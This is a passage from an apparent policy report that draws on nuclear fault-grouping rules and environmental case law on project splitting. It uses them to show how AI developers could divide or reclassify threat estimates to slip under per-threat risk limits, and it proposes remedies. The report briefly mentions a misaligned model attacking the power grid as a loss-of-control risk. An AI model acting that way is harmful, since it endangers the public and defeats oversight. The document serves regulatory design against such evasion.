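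Suppose a reactor loses its cooling four times in 1,000 years, from five equally likely causes, and its protection fails one time in 10,000. Cooling and protection then fail together with a frequency of 4 in 10 million a year, which is above the cut-off, so the operator must add a second safety system. If the operator lists the five causes as separate faults, each has a combined frequency of 0.8 in 10 million a year, just under the cut-off. The operator would then avoid the cost of the second system by changing only how it lists the faults, and the total risk would stay the same.

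### What British operators must add together

ONR tells inspectors that events leading to similar fault sequences "should not be subdivided to evade requirements" for safety measures. An operator may group similar events that the same safety measures protect against, adding up their frequencies and analyzing the most challenging event in the group.

An operator may divide a fault if its variations call on different safety measures. A large break in a reactor's pipework releases the pressure, so emergency water can flow in at low pressure without anyone acting. After a small break, the pressure may stay high until someone lowers it, using equipment that the large break does not require. The large and small breaks are therefore separate faults, but a medium-sized break that puts less demand on the same equipment as the large one belongs to the same fault as the large one. An inspector can apply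 this test by looking at the plant, without guessing why the operator divided the fault.

The right grouping can also depend on the safety argument. If the argument is that a container of radioactive material would survive being dropped, every way of dropping it belongs in one group. If the argument is instead that the container will not fall, operator errors, control faults and mechanical failures may each need different safeguards, so there is a case for treating them separately.

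In an appendix on frequencies, ONR addresses a less obvious way to understate a fault. An analyst who models only the worst version of a leak might also report only that version's frequency. Suppose the worst leaks happen 0.5 times in 1,000 years, and smaller leaks that need the same safety system happen three times in the same period. ONR expects the analyst to report the combined frequency of all these leaks, 3.5 in 1,000 years, which puts the fault in the top band.

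Grouping faults this way overstates the risk because it combines the frequency of the whole group with the severity of its worst member. That is acceptable here because the purpose is to test the protection. Operators estimate the plant's overall risk in a separate probabilistic analysis, where they may break faults down further, so an analyst can follow the grouping rule without losing useful detail.

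### Claims about conditions and time

Some operators lower their estimate of a fault's frequency by claiming that the fault matters only in certain circumstances, such as when a worker is standing nearby. ONR calls these circumstances "conditioning factors" and tells inspectors to look at them closely. The reduction may be justified if the fault would make no demand on the safety measures without the condition, but it may not be if the fault would only be milder and still make the same demand on the same measures. ONR also tells inspectors to challenge operators who rely on good luck that they can neither check nor control.

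An AI developer might claim that an attack on the power grid would kill thousands only during severe cold, which lasts five weeks a year. This would cut the 0.05% estimate for the electricity sector to about 0.005%. But the developer's safeguards would have to stop the same attack in July, so the weather is no reason to weaken them. The lower estimate is also doubtful, because an attacker can wait for winter.

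A short duration can reduce a frequency in the same way. Suppose an operation takes one week a year, and a fault would happen once in 200 years if the operation never stopped. The fault's true frequency is then about once in 10,000 years. ONR notes that design basis analysis may instead use the annualized rate, once in 200 years, because the plant must be under control even during rare activities. Under a similar rule, an AI developer applying for three months at a time would still have to report the annual figure of 0.4% for the infrastructure threat, so it could not get the threat under the limit by shortening the period.

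Under ONR's guide, operators write their own rules for grouping faults, and inspectors compare those rules with ONR's expectations. Regulators have therefore set a test for what counts as one fault, but not a complete list of faults.

### Event sequence families

American companies seeking licenses for advanced reactors, such as those cooled by gas, liquid metal or molten salt, can use a method that an industry project developed with Department of Energy support. Moe and Afzali (2020) describe it in *Modernization of Technical Requirements for Licensing of Advanced Non-Light Water Reactors*. An event sequence starts with something going wrong and continues through the responses of the plant and its operators until the plant is stable or radioactive material escapes. Analysts group sequences into a family if they have a similar starting event, challenge to the plant's safety functions, plant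 response and end state, and a similar release if there is one. They then add up the frequencies of the sequences in each family.

Each family becomes a single point on a frequency-consequence chart, which shows how often analysts expect the family to occur and what radiation dose it would cause at the site boundary over 30 days. A target line runs across the chart through these points:

| Frequency for the whole plant | Target dose at the boundary |
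|---|---|
| Once a year | 0.1 rem |
| Once in 10 years | 1 rem |
| Once in 100 years | 1 rem |
| Once in 10,000 years | 25 rem |
| Once in 2 million years | 750 rem, probably fatal |

For events rarer than once in 100 years, the target frequency falls faster than the dose rises, because the designers wanted to be stricter about worse accidents. Moe and Afzali describe the line as a way to draw attention to the most significant events, and they avoid calling either side acceptable or unacceptable.

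A family of sequences with a dose of 25 rem and a frequency of 4 in 10,000 a year is at four times the target frequency, just as the infrastructure threat is at four times its limit. If the family consisted of five equal sequences and analysts plotted them separately, each would have a frequency of 0.8 in 10,000 a year and meet the target. But analysts plot the family's total frequency, so splitting it doesn't change the result.

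The frequencies also apply to a whole plant, which may contain several small reactors. An accident that could happen independently in any of ten reactors therefore has about ten times the frequency it would have in one. Moe and Afzali chose to count frequencies per plant partly because the Fukushima disaster showed that analysts cannot adequately assess multi-reactor accidents one reactor at a time.

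### The reason American regulators give for grouping

In March 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued RG 1.254, *Technology-Inclusive Identification of Licensing Events for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, a voluntary guide for reactors of any design. The NRC suggests that applicants group starting events that are similar in the plant's response, the barriers that hold back radioactive material, the safety systems involved and what they must achieve, the timing, or the effect on operators. Its stated reason is to reduce the events to a "manageable and representative selection" that analysts can study efficiently, so any protection against splitting is a by-product.

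The difference in purpose affects how well the rules prevent splitting. ONR asks whether events need the same safety functions. Sequences in the families Moe and Afzali describe must be similar in several respects, and each additional requirement gives an applicant another reason to keep two sequences apart. For example, an applicant could argue that a broken pump and a power cut are different starting events even if both stop the cooling and the same backup system deals with them. The NRC also allows applicants to group event sequences by frequency. This would do little to prevent splitting unless applicants added the frequencies together first, because several small pieces of a frequent event would end up in the group for rare events.

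American nuclear engineers already knew about the problem that families could solve. Jamali (2010), in *Use of risk measures in design and licensing of future reactors*, criticized an earlier frequency-consequence chart that was applied to accident sequences one at a time. He imagined one reactor with ten sequences, each with a dose of 30 rem and a frequency of 2 in a million a year, and another with a single sequence with the same dose and a frequency of 20 in a million a year. The two reactors had the same total risk, but only the first passed.

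Jamali pointed out, without accusing anyone of evasion, that a complex reactor naturally has more accident sequences than a simple one, so the chart could penalize simpler designs. The number of sequences also depends on how the analyst builds the risk model, and he doubted that regulators could easily make everyone use the same level of detail. Families remove much of this modeling problem, because an analyst who models one accident as ten similar sequences has to add them up again. But a complex reactor keeps its advantage if its ten sequences really are different, because they stay in separate families and still pass.

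### Why similar threats are not enough

A grouping rule limits the risk in each group but not the number of groups. Suppose a plant has ten unrelated event families, each expected once in five years with a dose of 0.5 rem, which puts each one exactly on the target line. Together they would expose someone at the plant boundary to an average of 1 rem a year, ten times the US public limit of 0.1 rem.

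The American method therefore has a second stage. As Fleming, Wallace and Afzali (2018), in *Licensing Modernization Project Use of PRA to Select Licensing Basis Events*, put it in a short presentation, analysts evaluate events individually on the chart and collectively against cumulative targets. For all families together:

- doses above 0.1 rem at the site boundary should occur no more than once a year;
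- the average person within a mile of the site boundary should have no more than a 1 in 2 million chance each year of dying soon after an accident;
- the average person within ten miles should have no more than a 1 in 500,000 chance each year of a fatal cancer caused by an accident.

The ten families in the example would together produce a dose above 0.1 rem twice a year, so they would fail the first target even though each one passes on the chart.

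The cumulative targets are much looser at the severe end of the line. Moe and Afzali calculate that if an accident caused a dose of 750 rem at the boundary, less than 1% of the people within a mile would receive more than 300 rem, which they treat as the threshold for an early death. An accident of this size that happens once in 2 million years therefore uses less than a hundredth of the target for early deaths, so more than a hundred unrelated families could each have this dose and frequency before their combined risk reached the target.

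An operator who split one rare, severe family to get it past the chart would therefore probably still meet the cumulative target, which would keep the public's risk within the level the regulator accepts. But the split could still do harm, because designers also use the chart and its frequency categories to decide which equipment needs the strictest standards. If splitting made a family look less important, the equipment that controls it might be held to a lower standard. The family rule and the cumulative targets therefore can't replace each other.

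### Five ways to group the infrastructure threat

An AI regulator writing a grouping rule would have to decide what the members of a group must share. The infrastructure threat, with a risk of 0.4% a year against a limit of 0.1%, shows how much this choice matters. Suppose that three-quarters of the risk comes from people using the model through the developer's own service and the rest from attackers who steal a copy and run it themselves. Each of the five attack methods still carries a risk of 0.08% a year, as before.

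| What the attacks in a group must share | Resulting entries | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Target sector | Eight of 0.05% | All pass |
| Attack method | Five of 0.08% | All pass |
| Capability of the model | Exploiting software, 0.16%; deceiving or recruiting people, 0.24% | Both fail |
| Safeguards | Through the developer's service, 0.3%; with a stolen copy, 0.1% | The larger fails |
| Kind of harm | One of 0.4% | Fails |

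The capability row combines attacks through unknown flaws with tampering with a supplier's software, because both depend on skill with code. Phishing, stolen passwords and help from insiders make up the other row.

Grouping threats by target helps developers estimate the risk and warn the people who run hospitals or water systems, but there is little reason to apply the limit to each target separately. The developer trains one model and protects it with one set of safeguards for all sectors. If someone finds a way around the filter that blocks requests for help with hacking, all eight sectors are exposed at once. There is a stronger case for grouping by method, since a filter might catch phishing messages more reliably than malicious code. But if the same monitoring system has to catch both, that difference affects the risk estimate for each method and does not justify a separate limit.

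The strongest argument for grouping threats by safeguard is the one behind ONR's rule, that a regulator needs to know everything a safeguard has to stop to decide how reliable it must be. The rule also allows threats to be separated where there is a real difference between them. Filters and identity checks on the developer's service do nothing against a thief who runs the model on his own computers. Protection against theft depends instead on the security of the company's servers, so theft deserves its own entry, much like the small pipe break.

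This rule has two weaknesses. Developers design their own safeguards, so a company could train eight filters, one for each sector, and claim eight separate threats. The regulator would have to count filters as one safeguard if the same trick is likely to defeat them all. The rule can also produce very large groups. If the monitoring system that guards against cyberattacks also guards against most attempts to make biological weapons, the two would have to count as one threat. Their combined risk is the right figure for judging the monitoring system, but a 0.1% limit set for a single kind of attack may be too strict for both together. A regulator should therefore choose the limit and the grouping rule together.

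Grouping by capability makes more sense when a developer releases a model's weights for anyone to download. Users can remove the built-in safeguards, so the main decision is whether to release a model with that capability at all. But someone has to decide where one capability ends and another begins. A developer could call finding flaws in hospital software and finding flaws in power-station software two capabilities, which would again divide threats by target. A regulator could check whether the two skills improve together from one model to the next. If they do, the regulator has good reason to treat them as one capability.

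Grouping threats by kind of harm is the simplest rule to state, and the EU Code's four named risks roughly follow it. All catastrophic cyberattacks would count as one threat, whoever carried them out and however they did it. Developers would find this rule hard to evade, but it would give them little help in identifying which safeguard needs to improve. Some dangers also fit more than one kind. If a misaligned model attacked the power grid, that would be both a cyberattack and a loss of control.

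For models that people use through the developer's own service, grouping threats by safeguards is best justified, because it adds together the risks that a single safeguard failure would release. Grouping by capability is a reasonable substitute where the safeguards are easy to remove. Under either rule, dissimilar threats would remain in separate groups, so the regulator would still need a limit on total risk.

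### Writing rules without an agreed list

Nuclear engineers can agree on groups partly because every reactor has to perform the same few safety functions, such as controlling the nuclear reaction, removing heat and containing radioactive material. AI researchers have no comparable list, and the leading companies don't even agree on whether cyberattacks need their own category. A regulator that fixed detailed groups now might have to revise them within a year or two, and each revision would give developers another chance to argue for boundaries that suit them.

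The NRC faces a milder version of this problem with new reactor designs, and much of its guide is about procedure. The guide asks applicants to begin with "a blank sheet of paper," using a team of at least three people, because people who start from an old list may overlook events that aren't on it. Applicants who don't use the method with families must then assign every event sequence to a category, without eliminating any. They compare their list with those for similar plants only after that step, and justify the differences. An independent reviewer checks the result, and the applicant documents the reasons for its grouping.

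An AI regulator could adopt most of this procedure without waiting for an agreed list of threats. It should also require the developer to submit its rule for grouping threats before estimating the risks, just as *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* requires for the rule that combines those risks. If the developer later changed its grouping rule, it would have to explain the change and redo the calculation under the old rule.

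The regulator could also test a proposed rule before relying on it. Moe and Afzali want a method that gives different people a reasonably comparable set of events when they start from the same information. The regulator could give two teams the same descriptions of attacks, the same estimates and the same grouping rule, and have each team make its list separately. If the largest entry is 0.3% on one list and 0.05% on the other, the rule is still too vague to use in deciding whether a model may be released.

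## The case for assessing the whole undertaking, however it is divided

A grouping rule has to define what makes two threats alike. Under environmental law, the first question is instead whether two pieces of work belong to the same undertaking. If they do, the authorities must consider all the undertaking's effects on its surroundings, even if the developer has applied for permission in parts. European and American courts have applied tests of whether work belongs to one undertaking since at least the 1980s.

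### How size thresholds invite splitting

An environmental impact assessment is a study of what a proposed project would do to people, wildlife, soil, water, air, climate and heritage. Authorities must consider it before they allow the work to begin. The EU has had a directive on these assessments since 1985. The European Commission explains in *Environmental Impact Assessment of Projects* (2022), its collection of court rulings on the directive, that some projects always need an assessment. These include nuclear power stations, motorways, and roads of four or more lanes that are at least 10 kilometers long. Others, such as urban developments and flood defenses, need one only if their nature, size or location makes significant effects likely. Each country can decide this case by case or set thresholds, in a process called screening.

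With thresholds, officials don't have to study every small project, but developers have a reason to apply in pieces. A company planning a 36-kilometer, four-lane road could apply for four 9-kilometer sections, each below the threshold. European lawyers call this salami-slicing, and American lawyers call it segmentation. An analyst who divides a threat to get each part under a per-threat limit is doing the same arithmetic.

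However, a developer who splits a road project avoids only a study, a public consultation and some delay, because the directive doesn't forbid harmful projects or say how authorities should weigh harm against benefits. An AI developer who splits a threat model gets past a limit on the harm itself. Environmental law is therefore a good source of tests for what counts as one undertaking, but it offers little guidance on how much risk to accept.

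### The European rule against splitting

The leading European case is *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (1999). The European Commission took Ireland to the Court of Justice of the European Union for requiring assessments only for peat extraction above 50 hectares, new forests above 70 hectares and land reclamation above 100 hectares.

Machines had transformed small-scale peat extraction, and Ireland had at least 49 peat companies, yet no peat project had ever undergone an assessment. In the Burren, an expanse of limestone pavement in County Clare, a survey had found 59 recent reclamation sites covering 256 hectares. That is more than two and a half times the threshold, but the average site was only about 4 hectares, and nobody had assessed any of them. Ireland replied that the sites made up less than 1% of the Burren's roughly 30,000 hectares.

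The Court ruled against Ireland on two grounds. Ireland had set thresholds based on size without considering a project's nature and location, although even a small project can destroy a rare bog. It had also failed to ensure that developers could not defeat the purpose of the law by splitting projects. A country may still use thresholds, but it must consider the combined effects of the projects below them.

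Ireland had argued that the Commission needed to show that someone had abused the thresholds. The Court disagreed because the defect was in the wording of the Irish rules, and the Commission did not have to wait for damage before challenging rules meant to prevent it. An AI regulator could use the same reasoning to close a gap in its rules without accusing any developer of bad faith.

Ireland did have a rule against splitting forestry projects. It added to a project's area any adjacent land that the same applicant had planted in the previous three years. But it did not count land planted by neighbors, so thirty developers who each planted just under 70 hectares could have covered an area the size of the Pettigo Plateau, a bog of about 2,097 hectares, without an assessment. A single developer could also have planted just under 70 hectares, waited three years and planted the same amount next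 to it.

The Commission lost one part of its argument. It said that intensive sheep farming had degraded 60,000 hectares in the west of Ireland, but it failed to show that this farming was a "project". The number of sheep had grown farm by farm. Increased use of an AI model already on the market would raise a similar difficulty, because the total risk could grow without the developer releasing anything new.

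The Court has also applied the rule when nobody had split the project to avoid an assessment. An Italian company, Alpe Adria, wanted to build a power line about 48 kilometers long between Italy and Austria. Lines of its voltage need an assessment if they are longer than 15 kilometers, but only 7.4 kilometers would be in Austria, so the province of Carinthia decided that the project did not need one. In *Umweltanwalt von Kärnten v Kärntner Landesregierung* (2009), the Court held that the whole line counts toward the threshold, so Austria had to assess the project on its own territory.

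Under that judgment, the full length determines whether an assessment is required, but each country can still study the part it knows best. An AI regulator could likewise add all eight sector threats together to decide whether a developer needs stronger safeguards, then ask electricity experts to examine only the attacks on the grid.

### Parts that arrive one after another

Splitting is harder to recognize when the parts come years apart. Salzburg's airport got permission for an additional terminal in 2003 and opened it soon afterward. In 2004 it applied to expand onto about 210,000 square meters of land for hangars, warehouses and parking. Austrian law required an assessment only if changes to an airport would add at least 20,000 takeoffs and landings a year, and the expansion would not add that many.

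In *Salzburger Flughafen GmbH v Umweltsenat* (2013), the Court of Justice rejected that threshold because small and medium-sized airports would practically never reach it and it took no account of how many people lived nearby. The Court added that authorities may have to consider the combined effects of several projects to prevent splitting. But it left the Austrian court to decide whether the terminal, which was already in use, should be assessed together with the expansion. The Austrian judges had suggested looking for an "objective and chronological link" between projects, but the Court of Justice did not adopt this as its own test.

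A developer can also gain by starting work on one part before the authorities have considered the whole. A company in Vienna wanted to replace a hotel and an ice rink in the city's historic center with a complex covering about 1.55 hectares, with about 89,000 square meters of floor space. Austrian law required an assessment for such developments only if they covered at least 15 hectares and had more than 150,000 square meters of floor space. In its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-575/21* (2023), the Court of Justice said that thresholds this high exempt most urban projects in practice, and that location matters especially in a World Heritage Site. It also ruled that a city may not issue building permits for individual parts of a larger development before deciding whether the development needs an assessment, or while one is under way.

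Courthouse News reported that the developer in that case had withdrawn an earlier application and come back with a smaller plan. This differs from splitting, because nobody builds the part the developer gives up. An Austrian court later ordered an assessment of the latest version anyway, according to Vindobona's *Heumarkt Project and UNESCO*, and the investor said he would appeal.

The Commission's casebook sets out the Court's rule for projects that need several approvals in sequence. The authorities must assess the project's effects before the principal decision. If nobody can yet identify all the effects, they make a full assessment before the later decision that puts the first into practice. For an AI model, the decision to train may be the principal one if the developer has already planned what it will do with the model. But much of what a model can do becomes clear only after training,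 so a regulator would often need a second assessment before release.

### A split that the Court allowed

In 2013, the Australian company Global Petroleum applied for four permits to search for oil and gas in adjacent areas off the coast of Puglia, in southern Italy. Italian law limited each permit to 750 square kilometers, and each of the four areas was slightly smaller. The regional government objected that the limit applied to the company, which was asking for nearly 3,000 square kilometers.

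The Court of Justice sided with the company on the main point. According to its press release, *Judgment in Case C-110/20 Regione Puglia* (2022), a country may grant one operator several permits for adjacent areas if all operators have fair access and the authorities assess the cumulative effects. Stangl, in *'Salami Slicing' of Exploration Projects is not contrary to the Hydrocarbons Directive*, calls the outcome unsurprising because the directive gives countries a lot of discretion.

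The full judgment in *Regione Puglia* (2022) helps explain why this split was less troubling than the Irish ones. EU law limits the size of exploration permits mainly to protect competition, so that one company cannot reserve an area that several could explore more efficiently. Italy separately limited each company to 10,000 square kilometers, enough for 13 permits of the maximum size. Global Petroleum had also requested an environmental assessment for each of the four surveys, so none had escaped scrutiny.

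Whether splitting defeats a limit therefore depends on what the limit is for. A developer could fairly divide a risk among safeguards that work independently if an AI regulator set the limit only to decide when a particular safeguard needs a second check, but the same division would defeat a limit meant to protect the public from catastrophe. The regulator should state the purpose of each limit in advance, or it may have to argue about it in court.

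### When English courts treat two schemes as one

English law took its assessment rules from the EU directive, and English judges have decided many disputes about neighboring developments. Their basic test, from a 1991 case about Swale, in Kent, is that a development should not be considered alone if it is in reality an integral part of an inevitably more substantial one.

In *Burridge v Breckland District Council* (2013), for example, a developer wanted to build a plant to produce gas from biomass and, on a separate site, a plant to burn the gas for heat and power, with a pipe connecting them. The same council committee considered both applications on the same day. The Court of Appeal held that the council should have treated the two plants as one development when it decided whether they needed an assessment, because neither made sense without the other.

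In 2019 the High Court drew the earlier cases together in *Wingfield*, a dispute about up to 370 homes next to another site that already had permission. Lawrence, in *When two become one*, lists the four factors the court identified:

- whether the same person owns or promotes both sites;
- whether the same committee decides both applications on the same day, using reports that refer to each other;
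- whether one part can function without the other;
- whether each development is justified on its own merits and would go ahead independently.

The court decided that the two housing sites were separate projects. None of the factors is decisive alone, and the local authority makes the judgment. A court will intervene only if the authority was irrational or made a legal error. Lawrence concludes that such decisions can be easy to explain but difficult to predict.

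People can disagree widely about what counts as a single project. A bridge over a railway line in the west of England was meant to open up land for future housing, but it had no connecting road on either side, so it was useless without further building. The council and the High Court both thought the bridge could be assessed as a project in its own right, but the Court of Appeal decided that they were wrong. The law firm Brodies calls this a rare example of a court agreeing that salami-slicing had occurred. In another case Brodies describes, a pumping station for waste water counted as separate from the large housing scheme it would serve, because other developments would use it too.

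### Combined effects do not make one project

In *Larkfleet v South Kesteven District Council* (2015), the Court of Appeal considered a new road near Grantham and a proposed housing development beside it. The road would make the housing easier to build, but the council also wanted it to relieve traffic in the town. The court accepted that the road and the housing were separate projects, even though their effects on the area would combine. It also warned authorities to watch for developers who split what is really one project so that approval for the first part helps them win approval for the rest.

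Two projects can do serious damage together, and the law requires authorities to consider their combined effects even when the projects are found to be separate. When authorities decide whether a project needs an assessment, they must take account of existing and approved developments. If it does need one, the developer must describe the effects the project would have in combination with those developments.

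It still matters to a developer whether two developments are assessed as one project. Lawrence explains that studying their cumulative effects is generally a narrower exercise. Treating them as one project can also bring them above a threshold that neither would reach alone. A cumulative study may also miss some effects, especially if the plans for the second development are still vague. In a case about two offshore wind farms, the court allowed the minister to approve them without assessing a future extension to their substation, because there was too little reliable information about it.

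In a case about exploratory drilling in Austria, the European Court of Justice said that authorities must examine a project's effects jointly with those of other projects, even projects of a different kind. A quarry may therefore count when authorities decide whether a nearby road needs an assessment. For AI, this would support counting the risk from a misaligned model together with the risk from criminals who misuse the model, although a grouping rule might separate the two.

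A recent English case shows how a reviewer can take account of other projects without assessing their combined effect. A campaigner, Andrew Boswell, objected that the government had compared the carbon emissions of three road schemes with the national carbon budget one at a time. Brodies reports that the court found this approach logically coherent, partly because scientific guidance advised against combining the schemes. A single road's emissions will almost always look tiny compared with a whole country's. The approach may be acceptable for carbon, because the government is legally responsible for keeping the country within its budget by other means. AI developers who compared their own risk with the total from all AI systems would be using the same method, but there is no national budget for AI risk.

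### Independent utility in American law

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970 requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions, including decisions to approve private projects. American courts ask whether part of a project has "independent utility," meaning that it would be worth building even if the other parts were never built.

In *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985), the US Forest Service wanted to build a road into an Idaho forest so that companies could log it. It studied the road alone, found no significant environmental effects, and planned to study the timber sales later. A federal appeals court ruled that the Forest Service had to study the road and the sales together, because the logging could not happen without the road and the Forest Service would not build the road without the logging. The court also rejected the argument that the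 sales were still too uncertain to study, because they were certain enough to justify paying for the road.

An AI regulator could use that argument against a developer that says it cannot yet assess its future models. Anthropic's share prospectus, for example, relied partly on models the company expected to build. A developer that can describe its next models to investors should be able to include at least a rough estimate of their risk in a safety case.

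*Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. FERC* (2014) concerned four upgrades to the same stretch of a natural gas pipeline. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which approves such pipelines, had studied one upgrade without the other three. The appeals court found that the upgrades were physically connected, depended on one another and overlapped in time, and that together they produced a single improved pipeline. It sent the case back to the agency to consider the upgrades' combined effects.

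The Supreme Court has since given agencies much more freedom to decide how broadly to assess a project's effects. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway in Utah to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin. An appeals court said the board should have studied the extra drilling the railway would encourage and the refining of the oil. In May 2025, the Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0. According to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, the Court held that NEPA did not require the board to consider projects separate in time or place from the railway. *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025) adds that agencies need not analyze upstream or downstream effects outside their control.

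Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues "Course-Correcting" NEPA Decision* explains that the Court based this partly on the law's reference to "the proposed action." Judges must also defer to an agency's choices about the scope and detail of a study if those choices fall within what the Court called a "broad zone of reasonableness" (quoted in Linklaters' *SCOTUS Unanimously Limits Judicial Review and Narrows the Scope of NEPA*). Even when judges find a violation, they do not always have to cancel the approval.

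The ruling concerned other people's projects, so it did not permit an agency to split one project. But it makes the decision about what counts as one project more important. In England, a developer who persuades the council that two schemes are separate still has to describe their combined effects, whereas an American developer who persuades an agency of this may now avoid a study of the second scheme.

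For decades, regulations from the White House's Council on Environmental Quality required all federal agencies to study "connected actions" together, and the court in *Thomas v. Peterson* relied on them. The council withdrew the regulations in 2025, so each agency now follows its own procedures, and agencies no longer share a single definition of connected actions. Courts can still apply the independent-utility test from earlier cases, but they now have more reason to accept whichever definition an agency chooses.

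### Several changes to one factory

The same problem arises on a smaller scale under the US Clean Air Act. A large factory that changes its equipment needs a demanding permit if the change would increase pollution by more than a set amount, such as 40 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Two changes that each add 25 tons would avoid the permit if counted separately, but together they would add 50 tons and need one.

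The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted its current test in 2009, suspended it almost immediately, and brought it into effect in November 2018. Changes count as one project if they are "substantially related," which usually means that one depends on the other technically or economically. Happening at the same factory, at about the same time, or in support of the same general business is not enough. The EPA also presumes that changes three or more years apart are separate, but evidence of a real connection can overcome this presumption.

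This gives companies more certainty than the English factors do. An engineer can often say whether a new boiler is any use without a new turbine, and a manager can stop worrying about most changes from four years ago. But pollution from unrelated changes still adds up. If a factory installed four independent machines that each emit 25 tons a year, the rule would treat them as four projects, although people downwind would be exposed to the combined 100 tons. Several applications just below the threshold might arouse suspicion, but that alone would not make the machines substantially related.

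A presumption based on three years would also be far too generous for AI. A company may release several generations of models in that time, so a developer could spread one program of work over many releases, and the first would no longer count by the time it released the last.

### Delay, uncertainty and where to stop

One good reason to object to assessing whole undertakings is cost. Ireland told the Court of Justice that requiring assessments for very small areas of bog would end traditional turf-cutting, because the study would cost more than the turf was worth. At the other extreme, the board that approved the Utah railway had produced a study of more than 3,600 pages before the appeals court asked for more. The US Supreme Court complained that opponents of new infrastructure were using the law to delay projects or make them too expensive to build.

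Delay can also be dangerous. If an AI developer had to reassess every model and product before it could repair a flaw in one of them, the flawed version would stay in use longer. A regulator could avoid this by exempting changes that only reduce risk, as long as the developer included them in its next full assessment.

Developers also complain that they cannot predict what an authority will count as one project. The disagreement over the English bridge supports their complaint, and the Court of Appeal warned there that decisions in cases with different facts are of limited help. An uncertain test can discourage honest companies as well as evasive ones. But a precise test lets an evasive company work out exactly how to divide its project. Thirty landowners, for example, could comply with Ireland's 70-hectare rule and still cover an entire bog with trees.

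The most serious objection is that connections between projects have no natural end. The railway leads to oil wells, the wells to refineries, and the refineries to every car that burns the gasoline. Britain's Supreme Court ruled in *Finch* (2024) that a council had to consider the emissions from burning the oil that a proposed well would produce, while the American court did not look beyond the railway. Both courts were interpreting laws about the effects of a project, so a regulator can't find the right stopping point from the word "effects" alone.

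The chain is even longer for AI. A developer's model might help another company write software, which a third company uses to run a hospital, and text the model produces might later help train a competitor's system. No developer could assess all of this, and one that tried would produce a document too vague to be useful. The English rules offer a practical stopping point because they cover only developments that exist or already have approval.

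### Applying the tests to AI

Environmental law would treat the eight sector attacks in the infrastructure threat as possible effects of one undertaking, the release of a model. An assessment of a new road treats damage to a river and damage to a wood as effects of the same project. The eight estimates would be together from the start, so nobody would need the independent-utility test to recombine them. An assessment of the whole release would include all 0.4%, as well as the biological weapons and misalignment threats.

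The tests are useful when a developer divides its own activity, for example into versions, training runs or products. In the earlier example, each of five releases adds 0.08 percentage points to the infrastructure threat, which is within the limit of 0.1 on each increase.

| Question | Applied to the five releases | Value for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Would the developer release one without the others? | Probably yes, since each earns money | Low for releases, higher for preparatory work |
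| Can one function without another? | A new version of an old model can't; a model trained from scratch can | Moderate |
| Does the same company promote them all? | Yes | Easy to check, but true of nearly everything a company does |
| Are they close together in place or time? | Place has no clear meaning, and releases are often months apart | Low |
| What risk do they create in combination? | 0.4% if all remain in use | High |

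The independent-utility test works well for roads and pipelines, but it would leave this developer with five separate projects that all pass, because almost any model that a company can sell has a use of its own. The test would work better for activities that make sense only as preparation for something else. If a company trains a model purely to generate data for its successor, the two belong in one assessment, just as the Idaho road belonged with the logging.

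Functional dependence is more promising, because it applies to a model and the things that make it dangerous. A model that writes malicious code may pose little risk until the developer connects it to software that can run the code on other computers. If the developer submitted separate safety cases for the model and the software, a reviewer could ask whether the software was any use without the model. In *Burridge*, the court treated the gas plant and the power plant as one project because of this kind of dependence.

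Physical distance and a shared site have no good equivalent for AI. Copies of a model can run in many countries at once, and two models can be dangerous together without sharing a data center. National borders matter even less than they did for the power line. A regulator that counted only users in its own country would miss an attacker who used the model from abroad.

The distinction from *Larkfleet* is the most useful, because it lets a regulator treat each release as a separate project and still count the earlier ones. The fifth release would get its own safety case and tests, but the reviewer would compare the full 0.4% with the limit on total risk. The regulator would not have to prove that the developer had planned all five together.

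The total should include only the risk that remains. When a company withdraws an old model from its service, the risk from future use of that model largely disappears. But if anyone can download a model's weights, the developer cannot recall the copies, so that model should stay in the total for as long as people can use it to do harm.

Combined effects across several companies are harder to assess. The Irish forestry rule failed because it added up only one applicant's planting, and a rule that adds up only one developer's models would have the same gap. But a developer cannot estimate the risk from competitors whose tests and safeguards are secret. The regulator would have to collect the estimates and decide how much of the total allowed risk each company could use, as a planning authority does when several builders want to use the same road.

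Regulators could copy the Vienna rule on building permits almost unchanged. While a safety case for a family of models is under review, a developer should not be able to get separate approval for one product in that family. Otherwise the product might have millions of users before the review is finished, and the regulator would find it much harder to say no.

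## Moving risks between categories and splitting safeguards

A developer can get a whole, undivided risk past a limit by having reviewers judge it in a different category. This is reclassification. It is a harder test for the four remedies than splitting, because a remedy that adds entries together can't count a risk that has left the list. The infrastructure threat, at 0.4% a year against a limit of 0.1%, could pass in any of these ways:

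- The developer moves it to a category with a looser limit. If a regulator allowed 0.5% for attacks by foreign states, because governments share the job of stopping them, the developer could describe the attackers as states.
- The developer moves it to a lower severity band. If the limit of 0.1% applied only to attacks that kill at least 1,000 people, and smaller attacks had a limit of 1%, the developer could lower its estimate from 1,100 deaths to 900.
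- The developer moves it to a category with no limit, such as a list of subjects for further research.
- The developer treats it as someone else's responsibility, for example by arguing that power companies should defend their own networks.

Any of these changes could be correct. Developers put some threats in the wrong category at first, and they should be able to fix those mistakes when they learn more.

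### Accidents and anticipated transients

Nuclear regulators allow more damage from rare events than from common ones, so an operator can gain by classifying an event as an accident instead of an anticipated transient. An anticipated transient is a disturbance that engineers expect at some point in a reactor's life, and the fuel should survive it intact. An accident is rarer, and the rules permit limited damage to the fuel.

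The NRC's *Item B-3*, part of a 1978 list of licensing problems, describes a disagreement over these labels. In several cases, applicants had proposed classing certain events as accidents, while NRC staff classed them as anticipated transients. An applicant who won the argument would face an easier test without changing the reactor or dividing the event.

The NRC acknowledged that its design criteria, review plan and instructions to applicants were inconsistent with one another, and that industry standards bodies sometimes disagreed with it. The NRC did not accuse anyone of evasion. Staff planned to define the categories and specify the damage each one allowed. They thought this might even free some operators from restrictive requirements.

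The NRC later dropped the item as a separate issue, citing a February 1983 memorandum, because staff already dealt with such questions when they revised the review plan. It gave no general ruling on who had been right. That may have been reasonable for an agency that wrote the plan and could correct it. But AI developers mostly write their own categories and also decide which one a danger belongs in, so a regulator might never learn of a similar disagreement.

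### Factors that bring a figure under its target

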